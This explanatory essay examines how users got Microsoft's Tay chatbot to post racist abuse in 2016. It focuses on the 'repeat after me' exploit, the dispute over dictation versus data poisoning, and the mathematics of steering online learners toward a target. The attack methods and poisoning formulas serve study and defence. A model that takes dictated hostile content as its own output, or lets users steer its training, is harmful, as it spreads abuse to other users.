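# Microsoft's Tay chatbot and how users can steer a system that learns from them

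## What was Tay, and what happened to it?

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released to the American public on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later. Microsoft had advertised it as a program that would get smarter the more people talked to it. In those 16 hours, users got Tay to post praise of Hitler, denials of the Holocaust, a call for genocide, and insults aimed at women, Black people and Jews. The episode has become the standard example of what can go wrong when a system learns from people other than its developer, although people still dispute whether Tay learned the abuse or only repeated it.

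### What Microsoft built

Microsoft's Technology and Research group and its Bing search engine team made Tay. On the project's website, tay.ai, the company said that Tay was for research on "conversational understanding" and was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24, the main users of mobile chat services, according to the passages that Snopes (2016) quoted. The bot had the persona of a 19-year-old American girl and wrote in slang and emoji. Kati London, the researcher who led its development, was blunter about its purpose in BuzzFeed News's launch-day report: "It's really designed to be entertainment." A company spokesperson added that Microsoft hoped eventually to use the lessons to make its other products more personal.

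People could talk to Tay on Twitter, where its replies were public, and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* also listed Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, but according to *Tay AI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopaedia of internet culture, the bot did not answer users on those three. Twitter turned out to matter most because when someone got a shocking reply there, other people could see it and try the same thing.

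Tay also had functions that it performed on command. TNW (2016) listed jokes, stories, games, horoscopes and comments on users' photos. Programmers can write such functions in advance, and they do not require the system to learn. Tay was less consistent in ordinary conversation. When the BuzzFeed reporter, who had a week with the bot before its release, asked what people should know about Tay, the answer was "true and not true". The reporter found the bot reasonably good at one-to-one games but poor in group chats, where it lost track of who was speaking to whom.

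Microsoft gave only a rough account of what went into Tay. According to the website text copied in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, the primary source was anonymised public data that the developers had "modeled, cleaned and filtered", and a staff that included improvisational comedians wrote further material. That filtering took place before release, and Microsoft's promises about how it would handle the text that users typed afterwards were vaguer than the press coverage made them sound.

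Tay was widely quoted as a bot that learned from its users: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Reports often left out the rest of the sentence, "so the experience can be more personalized for you", which makes it a promise about one person's conversations with the bot. London similarly told BuzzFeed News that the bot would learn to speak "to you" in a more appropriate and relevant manner. When the reporter asked how, she called it "part of the special sauce".

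CIO reported that if users volunteered their nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status, Tay would keep the information in a profile that they could delete. Microsoft might also keep anonymised conversations for up to a year "to help improve the service", according to website text copied by a user of the forum Product Hunt. The company had therefore announced a personal profile for each user and an unspecified later improvement for everyone. Microsoft did not say in either case that what one stranger typed on Wednesday afternoon would alter the replies other strangers got that evening.

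### The Chinese predecessor

Microsoft had reason to expect a friendlier reception. In 2014 it had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China. According to a New York Times account relayed in an essay from Santa Clara University, millions of young Chinese people messaged XiaoIce every day, often after a break-up or the loss of a job, and many told it that they loved it. Fortune (2016) reported that XiaoIce had an audience of 15 million people on the social network Weibo. Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, put the number of XiaoIce users at about 40 million; the figures may count different platforms. Lee wrote that this success made his team wonder whether such a program would be as captivating in a very different culture.

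XiaoIce's record was only a limited test of safety. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without seeing anything like the trouble with Tay. But a developer can learn from millions of quiet conversations how a bot handles people who want to chat, and much less about how it will handle a few hundred people who want to break it and can share tactics. There were also signs of caution inside the company about the underlying technology. Fortune reported on launch day that Lee had told a conference earlier that month that Microsoft was not ready to put XiaoIce's techniques into Cortana, its voice assistant.

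### The sixteen hours

Know Your Meme puts Tay's first tweet at 8:14 am on 23 March but doesn't give a time zone. The last tweet went out just past midnight, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), whose updates are stamped in Eastern Time. If both times are Eastern, the gap is almost exactly the 16 hours that most accounts give.

Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, began posting about Tay on a section called /pol/, whose regulars enjoy provoking people they regard as conventional. Know Your Meme dates the first post there to about 2 pm Eastern. Russell Thomas, who went through the threads that week for his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), dates it to 11:00 am without naming a time zone. He stamped his own notes in Pacific time, three hours behind Eastern, so the two accounts agree if his 11:00 is also Pacific. In that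 case, adding three hours converts his other times to Eastern.

| Eastern time | Event | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March, 8:14 am (zone inferred) | Tay's first tweet | Know Your Meme |
| About 2 pm | First thread about Tay on /pol/ | Know Your Meme; Exploring Possibility Space gives 11:00 |
| About 7:50 pm (from 16:50, probably Pacific) | A Twitter user stumbles on "repeat after me" | Exploring Possibility Space |
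| About 7:55 pm (from 16:55, probably Pacific) | Someone posts instructions on /pol/ | Exploring Possibility Space |
| 24 March, just past midnight | Tay's last tweet before withdrawal | The Verge |
| 24 March, by 6:50 am | Microsoft is deleting offensive tweets | The Verge |

The first /pol/ thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations with the bot. Thomas's reading is that people spent several hours goading Tay more or less at random, without knowing how it worked, and got little except jokes. Then users discovered that if they typed "repeat after me" followed by a sentence, Tay would post that sentence under its own name. Within five minutes, someone had posted the method on the board with a demonstration. If the converted times are right, Tay went offline a little over four hours later.

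A second BuzzFeed News report, *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, describes a user who tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay. The user first got a polite refusal to comment, then succeeded with "repeat after me". Word also spread to 8chan, another message board. Users also sent in pictures of Hitler for a photo function in which Tay circled a face and added a caption.

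Some offensive replies came without any such prompt, and the argument over whether Tay learned from its users rests largely on these replies. Microsoft insiders told BuzzFeed News that the bot had filters for vulgarity and the like. The filters evidently did not stop it from repeating a sentence a user had just typed.

Tay was hard to supervise because it tweeted too fast for staff to read every tweet before it went out. The Verge counted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute over 16 hours.

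Microsoft staff seem to have intervened by hand at some point, though the evidence is indirect. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) describes a sustained effort by users to get the bot to approve of Gamergate, an online campaign notorious for the harassment of women in the video game industry. One early reply appeared to go along with them. Tay answered later questions with one of a couple of nearly identical replies that condemned the campaign and endorsed equality between the sexes. The Post took the change as a sign that Tay's editorial staff had begun to correct it. Thomas attributed the same replies to a fixed rule against trolling, which could have been in place since launch. If the Post has the order of the tweets right, a correction during the day is the better explanation, but the two tweets it reproduced are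 both dated 23 March and show no clock time.

Know Your Meme, citing the website SocialHax, reports that Microsoft was deleting tweets and altering the bot's ability to learn throughout the day. The deletions are well documented, at least from the next morning, when one tweet disappeared while the Post's reporter was writing about it. SocialHax is the only source for the claim that Microsoft altered the bot's learning. By the time AFP published *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) on 24 March, all the offensive posts had gone from Twitter and survived only as screenshots. This makes it hard to establish how Tay worked, because a screenshot of a reply may not include the message that prompted it.

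### What Microsoft said, and what it did next

Microsoft's account of the cause changed over two days. In its first statement, which The Verge added to its article on the morning of 24 March, Microsoft described the problem as a by-product of learning. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", the company said, adding that it was making "some adjustments". In a later statement, printed in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*, Microsoft no longer mentioned learning. It blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and said it had taken the bot offline in response.

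On Friday 25 March, Peter Lee published an apology on the company's blog. He wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" for the tweets and would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. He said his team had tested the bot under many conditions and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He took full responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for not foreseeing the attack. The BBC's report on the apology, *Tay*, and the Washington Post both noted that Lee did not explain exactly what the vulnerability was.

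These statements suggest different faults. If a bot goes wrong "as it learns", what users say to it changes how it behaves later. A vulnerability in its "commenting skills" could be just a command that should not have been available to the public. Microsoft did not explain how the two descriptions fit together. A press office's wording is weak evidence of what went wrong, but these few sentences are nearly all the company said at the time about the mechanism. People disagreed from the start about whether "attack" was a fair word for what the users did, and how much blame it shifted away from Microsoft.

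Tay came back online once, early on 30 March, when the account began to tweet "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Fortune (2016) described this as a loop in which the bot was answering itself and several other accounts. The messages flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. One tweet was about smoking drugs in front of the police, but the racist tweets did not return. Know Your Meme counted 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, nearly three times the average rate of launch day. Microsoft made the account private and told CNBC that it had put Tay online inadvertently during testing.

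The same day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented a future in which people would use computers by talking to them at the company's annual developer conference. Fortune (2016) reported that he said Tay "was not up to the market" and that "we are back to the drawing board".

Microsoft did not release Tay again. *Why Microsoft is betting its future on AI*, a feature written two years after XiaoIce's debut, called Tay a fiasco and reported that no English-language equivalent of XiaoIce was imminent. In December 2016, Microsoft released an English-language successor called Zo. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes a press report on the episode whose headline calls Zo "a censored version of Tay".

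### How a user's words can change a chatbot

Much about Tay depends on what happens to a message after the chatbot answers it. For example, a user might want a travel chatbot to recommend Lisbon when people ask whether to visit Lisbon or Oslo. Her messages can influence its answers in three ways: through the current conversation, through something the program stores, or through the numbers inside the model that produces the replies.

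Her simplest option is to tell it to. Many chatbots use the conversation so far to compose the next reply, so a message such as "recommend Lisbon from now on" can change every later answer in that chat. The effect ends with the chat, so somebody else who asks the same question gets the original bot, and so does she if she starts a new chat.

Her words have a longer effect if the program stores them. It may keep a separate memory for each user, so that it mentions Lisbon when she returns next week but other users see no difference. Or it may keep one database of replies for everyone. It might save her sentence "Lisbon beats Oslo any day" there and repeat it whenever a question mentions the two cities, so that strangers receive her opinion as the bot's own. The model itself has not changed, and the effect ends if the developer finds the entry and deletes it.

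The last route runs through the weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that shape its answers to every user. A toy version shows how a message gets in. Let the bot have a single weight, $w$, and let it recommend Lisbon with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}.$$

At $w = 0$ the bot picks each city half the time. Suppose the developer trains it on users' messages, treating each message that praises a city as an example of a good answer. The usual training step raises $w$ by $\eta(1-p)$ for a message praising Lisbon and lowers it by $\eta p$ for one praising Oslo, where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 0.1$, one message for Lisbon moves $w$ from 0 to 0.05 and the probability of picking Lisbon from 50 to about 51.2 per cent. A hundred such messages in a row raise the probability to about 90 per cent.

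Everyone who asks now gets the new odds, including people who never saw the messages. To undo the change, the developer has to train the bot back to the old odds or restore an earlier copy of the weights, because there is no entry to delete. This bot has a single number, but a modern language model has billions of weights, and one example shifts many of them slightly, which makes the change much harder to find by inspection.

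In this example the messages are the training signal, meaning the data, ratings or rewards that determine which way an update moves the model. The developer chose the formula and the learning rate, but the users decide whether $w$ goes up or down, so an outsider with a target in mind can use their messages to push the model toward it.

The timing of updates also matters. Online learning means updating a system after each new input or small group of inputs, while it is in use. The alternative is to collect data for days or months and update in one large batch. If a hundred people praise Lisbon to the toy bot in the morning and a hundred praise Oslo in the afternoon, a bot that learns online recommends Lisbon nine times in ten at midday but only about one time in seven by the evening, because the later messages outweigh the earlier ones. If the developer makes a single update overnight on all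 two hundred messages, they cancel out and $w$ stays at 0.

Online updating also lets a mischievous user see immediately whether a trick has worked and try another if it hasn't. Updating in batches gives the developer a chance to look through the data, discard some of it and test the new version before releasing it. The same choice exists for a shared database of replies, where a new entry can go live immediately or wait for an editor to review it.

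Both ways of updating count as continual learning from deployment, which means repeatedly updating a released system on data from its use. The practice is now common. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from users as one of the three main sources for the models behind ChatGPT. Microsoft uses consumer data from Copilot, Bing and MSN to help train Copilot's models, unless the user opts out. OpenAI describes developing its models in stages, with further improvement after release, which sounds much more like updating in batches than after every message.

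### Which route was open in Tay

Microsoft has never published Tay's architecture, and the public evidence fits more than one of these routes. "Repeat after me" required only the current conversation, since the bot just had to copy a sentence it had received. The profile with the user's nickname and favourite food was a stored memory. Keeping conversations for up to a year to improve the service is consistent with training the weights in batches, but also with having people read the transcripts.

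Tay was online for only about 16 hours, which somewhat limits the possible explanations. If Microsoft updated Tay's weights only in batches, and the first batch was due after that, nothing users typed on 23 March could have changed the weights before the bot went offline. For one user's abuse to have changed Tay's replies to another user that same day, Tay must have had either online learning or a shared store of phrases that took in new material immediately, unless staff added the material by hand, which nobody has suggested.

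Several outsiders assumed that Tay kept one store of language for all its users. Ftrain described Tay as a program that copied pieces of its input into a database of stock phrases, rearranged them, and later repeated them to other people. Know Your Meme similarly inferred from screenshots that Tay had a controlled vocabulary, which the day's conversations added to. Both accounts describe how the bot looked from the outside.

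In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas proposed that Tay drew part of its behaviour from ALICE, an open-source chatbot made of hand-written rules that pair a pattern in the user's message with a reply. He had found a public set of ALICE rules with entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". His proposal is plausible, but the rules match Tay's behaviour only loosely. In the live version of ALICE that he tried, "repeat after me" produced only three dots, while "repeat this" returned the user's words. The rules he found for "repeat after me" did not echo anything either, and the reply in one of them told the user to stop playing word games. Microsoft's engineers could have rewritten such a rule or written their own, since a repetition game is an obvious feature for a playful bot.

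A commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft Research, gave another account, saying that Tay was really a search engine and had no more to do with AI than Google's. If so, Tay would have looked up its replies rather than composed them, and the question would be whether users' messages were added to the collection it searched. The comment doesn't make this clear, and nobody has confirmed who wrote it. Thomas also acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong.

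## Did users change what Tay had learned, or only dictate its words?

People who traced Tay's offensive tweets back to the messages that prompted them mostly found dictation, where users get a system to repeat their words without changing how it answers later. They also found some offensive replies that nobody had dictated, which are the main evidence that users changed what Tay had learned, but these replies have other possible explanations. No one outside Microsoft has shown that Tay reused anything one user typed in a reply to another.

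### Four explanations

Suppose a user makes up an odd sentence, "the moon is a retired dentist", and gets Tay to post it. An hour later, a stranger who has never seen the sentence asks Tay about the moon. Tay's answer depends on whether it learned from the first user or only repeated the sentence.

If Tay was only following a "repeat after me" rule, a stranger who talked to it later would get an ordinary answer, because the rule copies the user's text into a tweet and keeps nothing for later conversations. In that case, every offensive tweet should come straight after a request to repeat it, and the wording should match.

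Tay may instead have stored what users typed and drawn on it later. The stranger might then read that the moon is a retired dentist, or get half of that sentence joined to half of another. Public Radio Tulsa (2016) stated as fact that Tay was designed to watch what others were saying online "and then repeat back those lines". Fortune (2016) wrote that Tay seemed designed to repeat other users' statements to engage people, as earlier chatbots such as SmarterChild had done. "Repeating users" can describe both storage and dictation, but only storage affects what the stranger reads. If Tay reused stored text, the borrowed words should appear in its tweets only after a user has typed them.

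Tay could also have been a statistical model whose weights Microsoft updated after each small group of messages. One message linking the moon to dentists would hardly matter, but several hundred might make Tay more likely to connect the two, even in sentences that nobody had typed. Its tweets would then change gradually over the day, and the same question would get a worse answer in the evening than in the morning.

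The last possibility is that the offensive material was already in the public data Microsoft used to build Tay. In that case, the stranger would hear nothing about dentists, but might hear something just as strange that somebody had posted online in February. Such replies should appear from the first hour, whatever users had taught the bot.

More than one of these explanations could be true. Tay could repeat text on request, so the dispute is about whether it also stored users' phrases or learned from them. Users changed how Tay behaved towards other people only if it did at least one of these.

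### What would settle it

The strongest evidence that users changed what Tay had learned would be a phrase they taught it reappearing in a reply to an unrelated user who hadn't prompted it. The phrase would have to be distinctive, because Tay could have learned a common insult before its release. Word-for-word copies would suggest that Tay stored what users wrote, while new sentences on the same theme, becoming more frequent through the day, would suggest that its model was being updated during the conversations.

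To look for this, an investigator would need every message Tay received and every reply it sent, with times and senders, including the conversations on Kik and GroupMe. Searching the original data for the same phrases would also help, but neither the message record nor the data is public. While Microsoft was deleting Tay's tweets, the blogger Durusau asked whether anyone had a complete log of them. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) points out that Microsoft described the original data only as "public data".

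Logs can make this kind of question easy to answer. Russell Thomas, whose blog is the source of the "repeat after me" timeline, quoted bitshepard, a developer on the forum Hacker News whose own chatbot had turned "casually racist" a day or two after it went live. The developer used the logs to trace the change to one vitriolic user. The story is unverified, but it describes an investigation that outsiders could not carry out on Tay.

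### The case for dictation

In a 2016 post on Exploring Possibility Space, Thomas first argued that dictation had done lasting damage. He wrote that the dictated text entered Tay's language system and became "reusable and remixable" in later conversations. He added that Tay was built to learn in real time, so the more the trolls used these phrases with it, the more it reinforced them.

In an update stamped 5:25 pm Pacific time, he wrote that he now thought the paragraph was wrong, because he had searched and found no evidence that Tay used the inserted text later. Tay appeared to repeat the words only immediately after a user prompted it, and users then spread those replies through retweets and screenshots.

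The retraction deserves some weight because Thomas looked for what his own theory predicted and did not find it. But he doesn't say how many tweets he read. Microsoft had also been deleting offensive tweets by then, and reused abuse was the sort it would have removed.

The order of events is also weak evidence that users only dictated Tay's words. According to Thomas's timeline, users of /pol/ goaded Tay for almost six hours before anyone found the command, and he saw no sign that this had poisoned it. If abusive messages were pushing a learning model towards abuse, those hours ought to have had some effect. They might have had none if the model learned slowly, or if the board's messages were a small part of what Tay received that day.

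Davi Ottenheimer, a security blogger, argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that Tay was "backdoored, not turned", meaning that Microsoft had left a command open to the public and that learning had nothing to do with the abuse. Of the "tens of thousands" he had analysed, he wrote, "it was almost always dictation as the cause". He explained that so many people thought otherwise because users would dictate a sentence and then take a screenshot of Tay's tweet alone, which made the bot seem to have come up with it.

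This is the largest check anyone claims to have made, but readers can't repeat it. Ottenheimer gave no count of the exceptions and did not explain how he sorted the tweets. It is unclear whether the tens of thousands were offensive tweets or tweets of all kinds. He described the examples he posted as a "small non-random sample". Elsewhere in the same piece he wrote that "any" objectionable statement began with someone saying "repeat after me", which is a stronger claim than "almost always".

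He also cited The Verge as having reached the same conclusion after searching Tay's tweets. The Verge wrote that "many" of the nastiest ones were copies. His quotation stops just before The Verge adds that some of the weirder ones were unprompted.

Thomas and Ottenheimer cite each other, so they are not independent sources. Thomas credited Ottenheimer with discovering that users were exploiting "repeat after me", and Ottenheimer then cited Thomas as having proved him right. What Ottenheimer called "scientific proof" was largely Thomas's idea that Tay borrowed its rules from ALICE, the open-source chatbot. But Thomas used the word "infer" in Exploring Possibility Space, and allowed that Tay might have used a similar library instead.

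The inference has some support. Wallace wrote in *History of Alice* that ALICE had more than 40,000 rules, which he called categories. A team that adopted a library of that size could easily have overlooked one awkward rule. But nobody has found any of ALICE's code in Tay. The case for dictation doesn't depend on ALICE, because the threads show Tay repeating text on request, regardless of who wrote the rule.

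Thomas also suspected that Tay had other hidden commands like "repeat after me". If he was right, some replies that look spontaneous may have been responses to triggers nobody recognised.

The anonymous commenter's claim to Thomas that Tay was "a search engine" is weak evidence. The commenter said they worked on Tay in its relatively early stages and left Microsoft Research because they disagreed with its direction. Even if this is true, they might not have known how the released version handled users' messages.

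### The replies that nobody dictated

The Guardian reported the best-known counterexample. A user having an unremarkable conversation with Tay asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism."

Thomas found a copy of this Twitter thread in Google's cache and agreed that it was not a case of "repeat after me". That makes it better evidence than most other examples in circulation. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* reported that users had dictated offensive comments in "some — but not all" instances, but Thomas noticed that its pictures seemed to come from posts by trolls, so he couldn't tell what had come before the tweets they showed.

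There are other replies of the same sort:

- New America cites Tay's answer to the question "Did the Holocaust happen?", which was that it was made up.
- TechRadar reported that Tay met a piece of pro-Trump bait with "heard ppl saying i wouldn't mind trump, he gets the job done".
- The Verge found that Tay had called feminism a cult and a cancer but also declared its love for it. Tay praised Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, in one tweet and insulted her in another, and nobody had asked it to repeat either remark.

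The Verge concluded that "some of the bad stuff Tay is being told is sinking in". The Guardian, as Exploring Possibility Space quoted it, thought that in most cases Tay was only repeating users, but that "the nature of AI means that it learns from those interactions". That generalisation is false, since many AI systems stay fixed while people use them. Neither publication identified an earlier message that Tay had learned the Gervais reply from.

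The reply can be explained without assuming that users had changed what Tay had learned. The question supplied the name and the topic, so Tay needed only some association between atheism, Hitler and totalitarianism, which people have long argued about on the internet. Thomas read the sentence as typical output from a program that draws on a large body of text and fits the pieces together badly. He suggested that if the same program had been asked whether Gervais was a Christian, it might have replied that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity.

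Programs that learn nothing from their users can give answers like this. In *TayAndYou*, Smerity describes a conversational model that Google researchers had trained on film and television subtitles. When someone asked it what was immoral, it answered "the fact that you have a child". Nobody had taught it to say this; it was producing something close to a line of film dialogue, and people read an opinion into it.

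Something similar may explain the answer about the Holocaust. People who ask online whether the Holocaust happened often deny it. A bot built from public posts could have been exposed to that question alongside the denial many times before its release.

Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets. If it never changed and only one reply in 20,000 was badly offensive by accident, there would still be about five in the day, and the chance of at least one would be over 99 per cent. Users were looking for such replies and sharing the worst, so a handful of them is roughly what one should expect whether or not Tay was learning. A rise in the rate during the day would be better evidence of learning, but one would have to compare answers to the same question, because a bot that never changes will give more offensive answers if people ask it nastier questions.

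Smerity believed that the original data explained most of the trouble. He wrote that Tay was "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet" and that it was entirely possible it did no online learning at all. He showed that one witty-looking reply was a copy of a response from a month earlier. He thought many of the replies that attracted the most attention, whether clever or offensive, repeated earlier text almost exactly.

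A statistical model can copy in this way without anyone intending it. Smerity describes Mark V. Shaney, a 1984 bot that chose each word according to how often it had followed the few words before it. After "once upon a", such a program will nearly always choose "time". If an unusual run of words occurs only once in its data, the program has only one continuation to choose from, so it can reproduce somebody's sentence.

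The month-old reply is good evidence that Tay could reproduce text from before its release. It's weaker evidence about the abuse, because the example was a joke and Smerity didn't publish the comparisons behind his wider claim. Microsoft had said it cleaned and filtered the data. Smerity also acknowledged he was speculating about the type of model.

The other undictated replies are inconclusive. Tay's conflicting replies about feminism and Jenner look more like the output of a program drawing on people who disagree than of one moving steadily towards a single view. But without the times of the tweets, nobody can tell whether the hostile ones came later. The reply about Trump most suggests that Tay stored what users wrote, because "heard ppl saying" could be a stock opening to which Tay attached a user's sentence. But Trump was running for president, so the sentence could have come from any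 public data from the previous few months.

### From "a vulnerability" to "poisoned" data

In Microsoft's apology, Peter Lee wrote that a coordinated attack had "exploited a vulnerability" in Tay. That description fits a repeat command left open to the public, but it would also fit a learning system that accepted anything users typed.

The later and much more specific account is the "Tay Poisoning" entry in *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. Data poisoning means supplying training data to make the trained system behave as the supplier wants. According to the entry, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, and users skewed that data towards racist language with the "repeat after me" function. The entry says Tay then "internalized" the language and repeated it to users who had not prompted it.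 This is close to the theory that Thomas published and withdrew in March 2016.

MITRE's entry lists Microsoft as the reporter, but it contains no logs, code or training data. It would outweigh everything outsiders have said about Tay if Microsoft's engineers had written it from their own logs, but nothing in it shows that they did. Its four references are all public: Lee's apology, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the AI Incident Database's collection of press reports, and an entry in AVID, another database of AI vulnerabilities. The AVID entry's number dates it to 2022, two years after MITRE created its entry.

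An earlier version of the account makes it less likely that it was based on inside knowledge. MITRE's catalogue grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, whose *Case Studies Page* already stated that users had poisoned Tay's training data. That page credits Microsoft with reporting two attacks on its own systems, but it names no reporter for Tay. Its only sources for Tay are Lee's post, which doesn't mention poisoned training data, and the IEEE Spectrum article.

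IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) claims that Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it "unprompted". Its one example is a user who "innocently" asked whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist.

MITRE's current entry uses almost the same words. It refers to Tay's "internalization" of the language and says Tay "unpromptedly" repeated it to "innocent users". None of this is in the earlier version, so the expanded entry probably paraphrases the magazine. If so, the only concrete example behind the claim is the Gervais reply, which doesn't show that Tay learned anything from its users.

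Microsoft may still have had private reasons for letting itself be named as the reporter. The company knew how Tay worked, so its approval of the account would be some evidence that the account is accurate. But the public record doesn't show who at Microsoft reported the case, what they knew, or whether they checked the wording.

Tay is now commonly cited as an example of data poisoning. *Subverting AI's Intellect*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, lists it among real-world cases. eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* teaches students that malicious users manipulated Tay's learning process. Both use Tay to illustrate a danger that is real in other systems, but neither set out to investigate what happened inside Tay.

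### How much of the popular account survives

Users got Tay to post racist abuse, and some of them shared a method for doing so. The popular account is that they taught the chatbot to be racist in less than a day, but it is unproven that Tay learned this from them.

The best evidence that users changed what Tay had learned is Microsoft's first statement, which attributed the offensive replies to learning and said they reflected the interactions some people were having with the bot. Microsoft was in a position to know, but a press officer could have written the same about any product advertised as a learning chatbot, before the engineers had found the cause. Microsoft also dropped the point in its next statement.

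Ottenheimer's opposite claim, that the abuse had nothing to do with learning, is also too strong. A "repeat after me" rule can't produce the Gervais reply. If that reply came from the original data, Tay had in a sense learned it, but from strangers' posts that Microsoft had collected before the launch.

If users dictated most of the worst tweets and most of the rest came from Tay's original data, that would explain nearly everything on record without users having changed Tay at all. This is probably the best reading of the evidence, but the surviving screenshots would look much the same if Tay had stored some phrases and reused them the same evening. Microsoft could have checked by searching its logs for dictated sentences that turned up later in other users' conversations. If it did, it has not published the result.

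## How does deliberate steering differ from feedback that nobody directs?

People can unintentionally change a chatbot that learns from them. If users tend to reward flattery and the developer trains on their ratings, the chatbot will flatter more. This is an undirected feedback effect, a change that arises because a system trains on reactions to its own outputs. In steering, an outsider (anyone other than the developer who can supply input) deliberately chooses messages or ratings to move the system towards a target. Nobody has shown that either happened in Tay, but both are possible in any system that trains on what its users send.

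### One update, two sources of input

Both work through the same arithmetic. When a system that learns online trains on one input, its weights change like this:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t, x_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the old weights, $w_{t+1}$ for the new ones and $x_t$ for the latest input, such as a message with its rating. The loss, $L$, measures how badly the model does on that input by the developer's standard. The gradient, $\nabla L$, is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and the minus sign moves the weights the opposite way. The step size, $\eta$, is the learning rate from the Lisbon example. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) gives the same rule with an added regularisation term, which developers typically use to keep weights from becoming too large.

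The travel bot in that example followed this rule. Its loss was $-\ln p$ on a message praising Lisbon and $-\ln(1-p)$ on one praising Oslo.

In the undirected case, $x_t$ depends on how the model has behaved. Travellers go to Lisbon because the bot suggested it, enjoy themselves and write in to say so, but nobody picks a message for what it will do to $w$. A steerer has target weights, $w^*$, and picks whichever available message will leave the model closest to them:

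$$x_t = \arg\min_x \left\| w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t, x) - w^* \right\|$$

Teachers can use this rule too. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher who speeds up a learning program by choosing each example based on the program's current performance. *Iterative Machine Teaching without Teachers* (2020) gives the rule for an "omniscient" teacher, who knows the learner's weights and how it updates them. The mathematics is the same whether the teacher is aiming for a good model or a bad one.

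Attackers can steer a learning system without complete information. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats the attack as a control problem, in which the attacker keeps adjusting as conditions change. In experiments, its attacker came close to the best possible result without knowing what data would arrive next. In *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), the attacker weighs the learner's distance from the target against the size of the alterations to the data. But these attackers can alter data already on its way to the learner, while ordinary users can only add their own. The people goading Tay saw only its replies, so at best they could try something, look at the result and try again.

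### What happens after a correction

One way to tell deliberate steering from undirected feedback is to correct the model and see whether the input changes to push it back. Suppose an outsider wants the travel bot to recommend Lisbon 90 per cent of the time, and has stopped writing because it now does. The developer resets $w$ to 0, which returns the bot to 50 per cent. If the outsider is watching, she starts praising Lisbon again, and about a hundred messages bring the bot back to 90 per cent.

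The bot's return to its old behaviour is not enough to show that someone steered it, though. Suppose that six of every ten messages come from people who went where the bot sent them and praised the place. The other four come from people who chose for themselves, and three of those praise Lisbon. On average, the bot's chance of recommending Lisbon moves towards the share of messages that praise it, and settles at 75 per cent. If the developer resets that chance to 50 per cent, the share of messages praising Lisbon drops to 60 per cent. Because that is still above 50, the bot climbs back to 75 per cent without anyone steering it. But here the correction reduced the praise for Lisbon, whereas the steerer responded to the correction by sending more.

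A rise in praise after a correction may not mean that someone is steering the system. If crowds spoil Lisbon, sending fewer people there will improve visitors' reports, so praise will rise just as it would if someone were steering.

A stricter version of the test changes how the bot learns but keeps its answers the same. For example, the developer could train it on star ratings instead of messages. Travellers who are only reacting to their holidays have no reason to behave differently. Someone who wants Lisbon at 90 per cent will switch to the ratings once she works out that messages no longer count.

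She may never work it out, or may give up, so a developer who sees no response cannot rule out steering. A change in the input that follows the new training method is much better evidence of steering, provided users had no other reason to change their input.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-developed theory of undirected feedback. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

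Ordinary learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replaced it with $\mathcal{D}(w)$, the distribution of data that people produce when the developer releases a model with weights $w$. The developer then retrains on the data that the last model brought about:

$$w_{k+1} = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}(w_k)}\, L(w, x)$$

In words, the new weights are those with the lowest average loss on data collected while the old weights were in use.

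Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin, which can be recast as a loan. A bank lends to a risky group of borrowers, 70 per cent of whom would default if the bank gave everyone a default score of 50 per cent. Each ten-point increase in the score raises their interest, which adds two points to the default rate. The bank trains its model on the first data and scores the group at 70 per cent. Defaults rise to 74 per cent, so the bank retrains and raises the score to 74, and defaults rise to 74.8. The process settles at 75 per cent, where the forecast matches the outcome and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. They proved that retraining converges if the loss function is suitably well behaved and people's behaviour does not respond too strongly to changes in the model, but that otherwise it may never settle.

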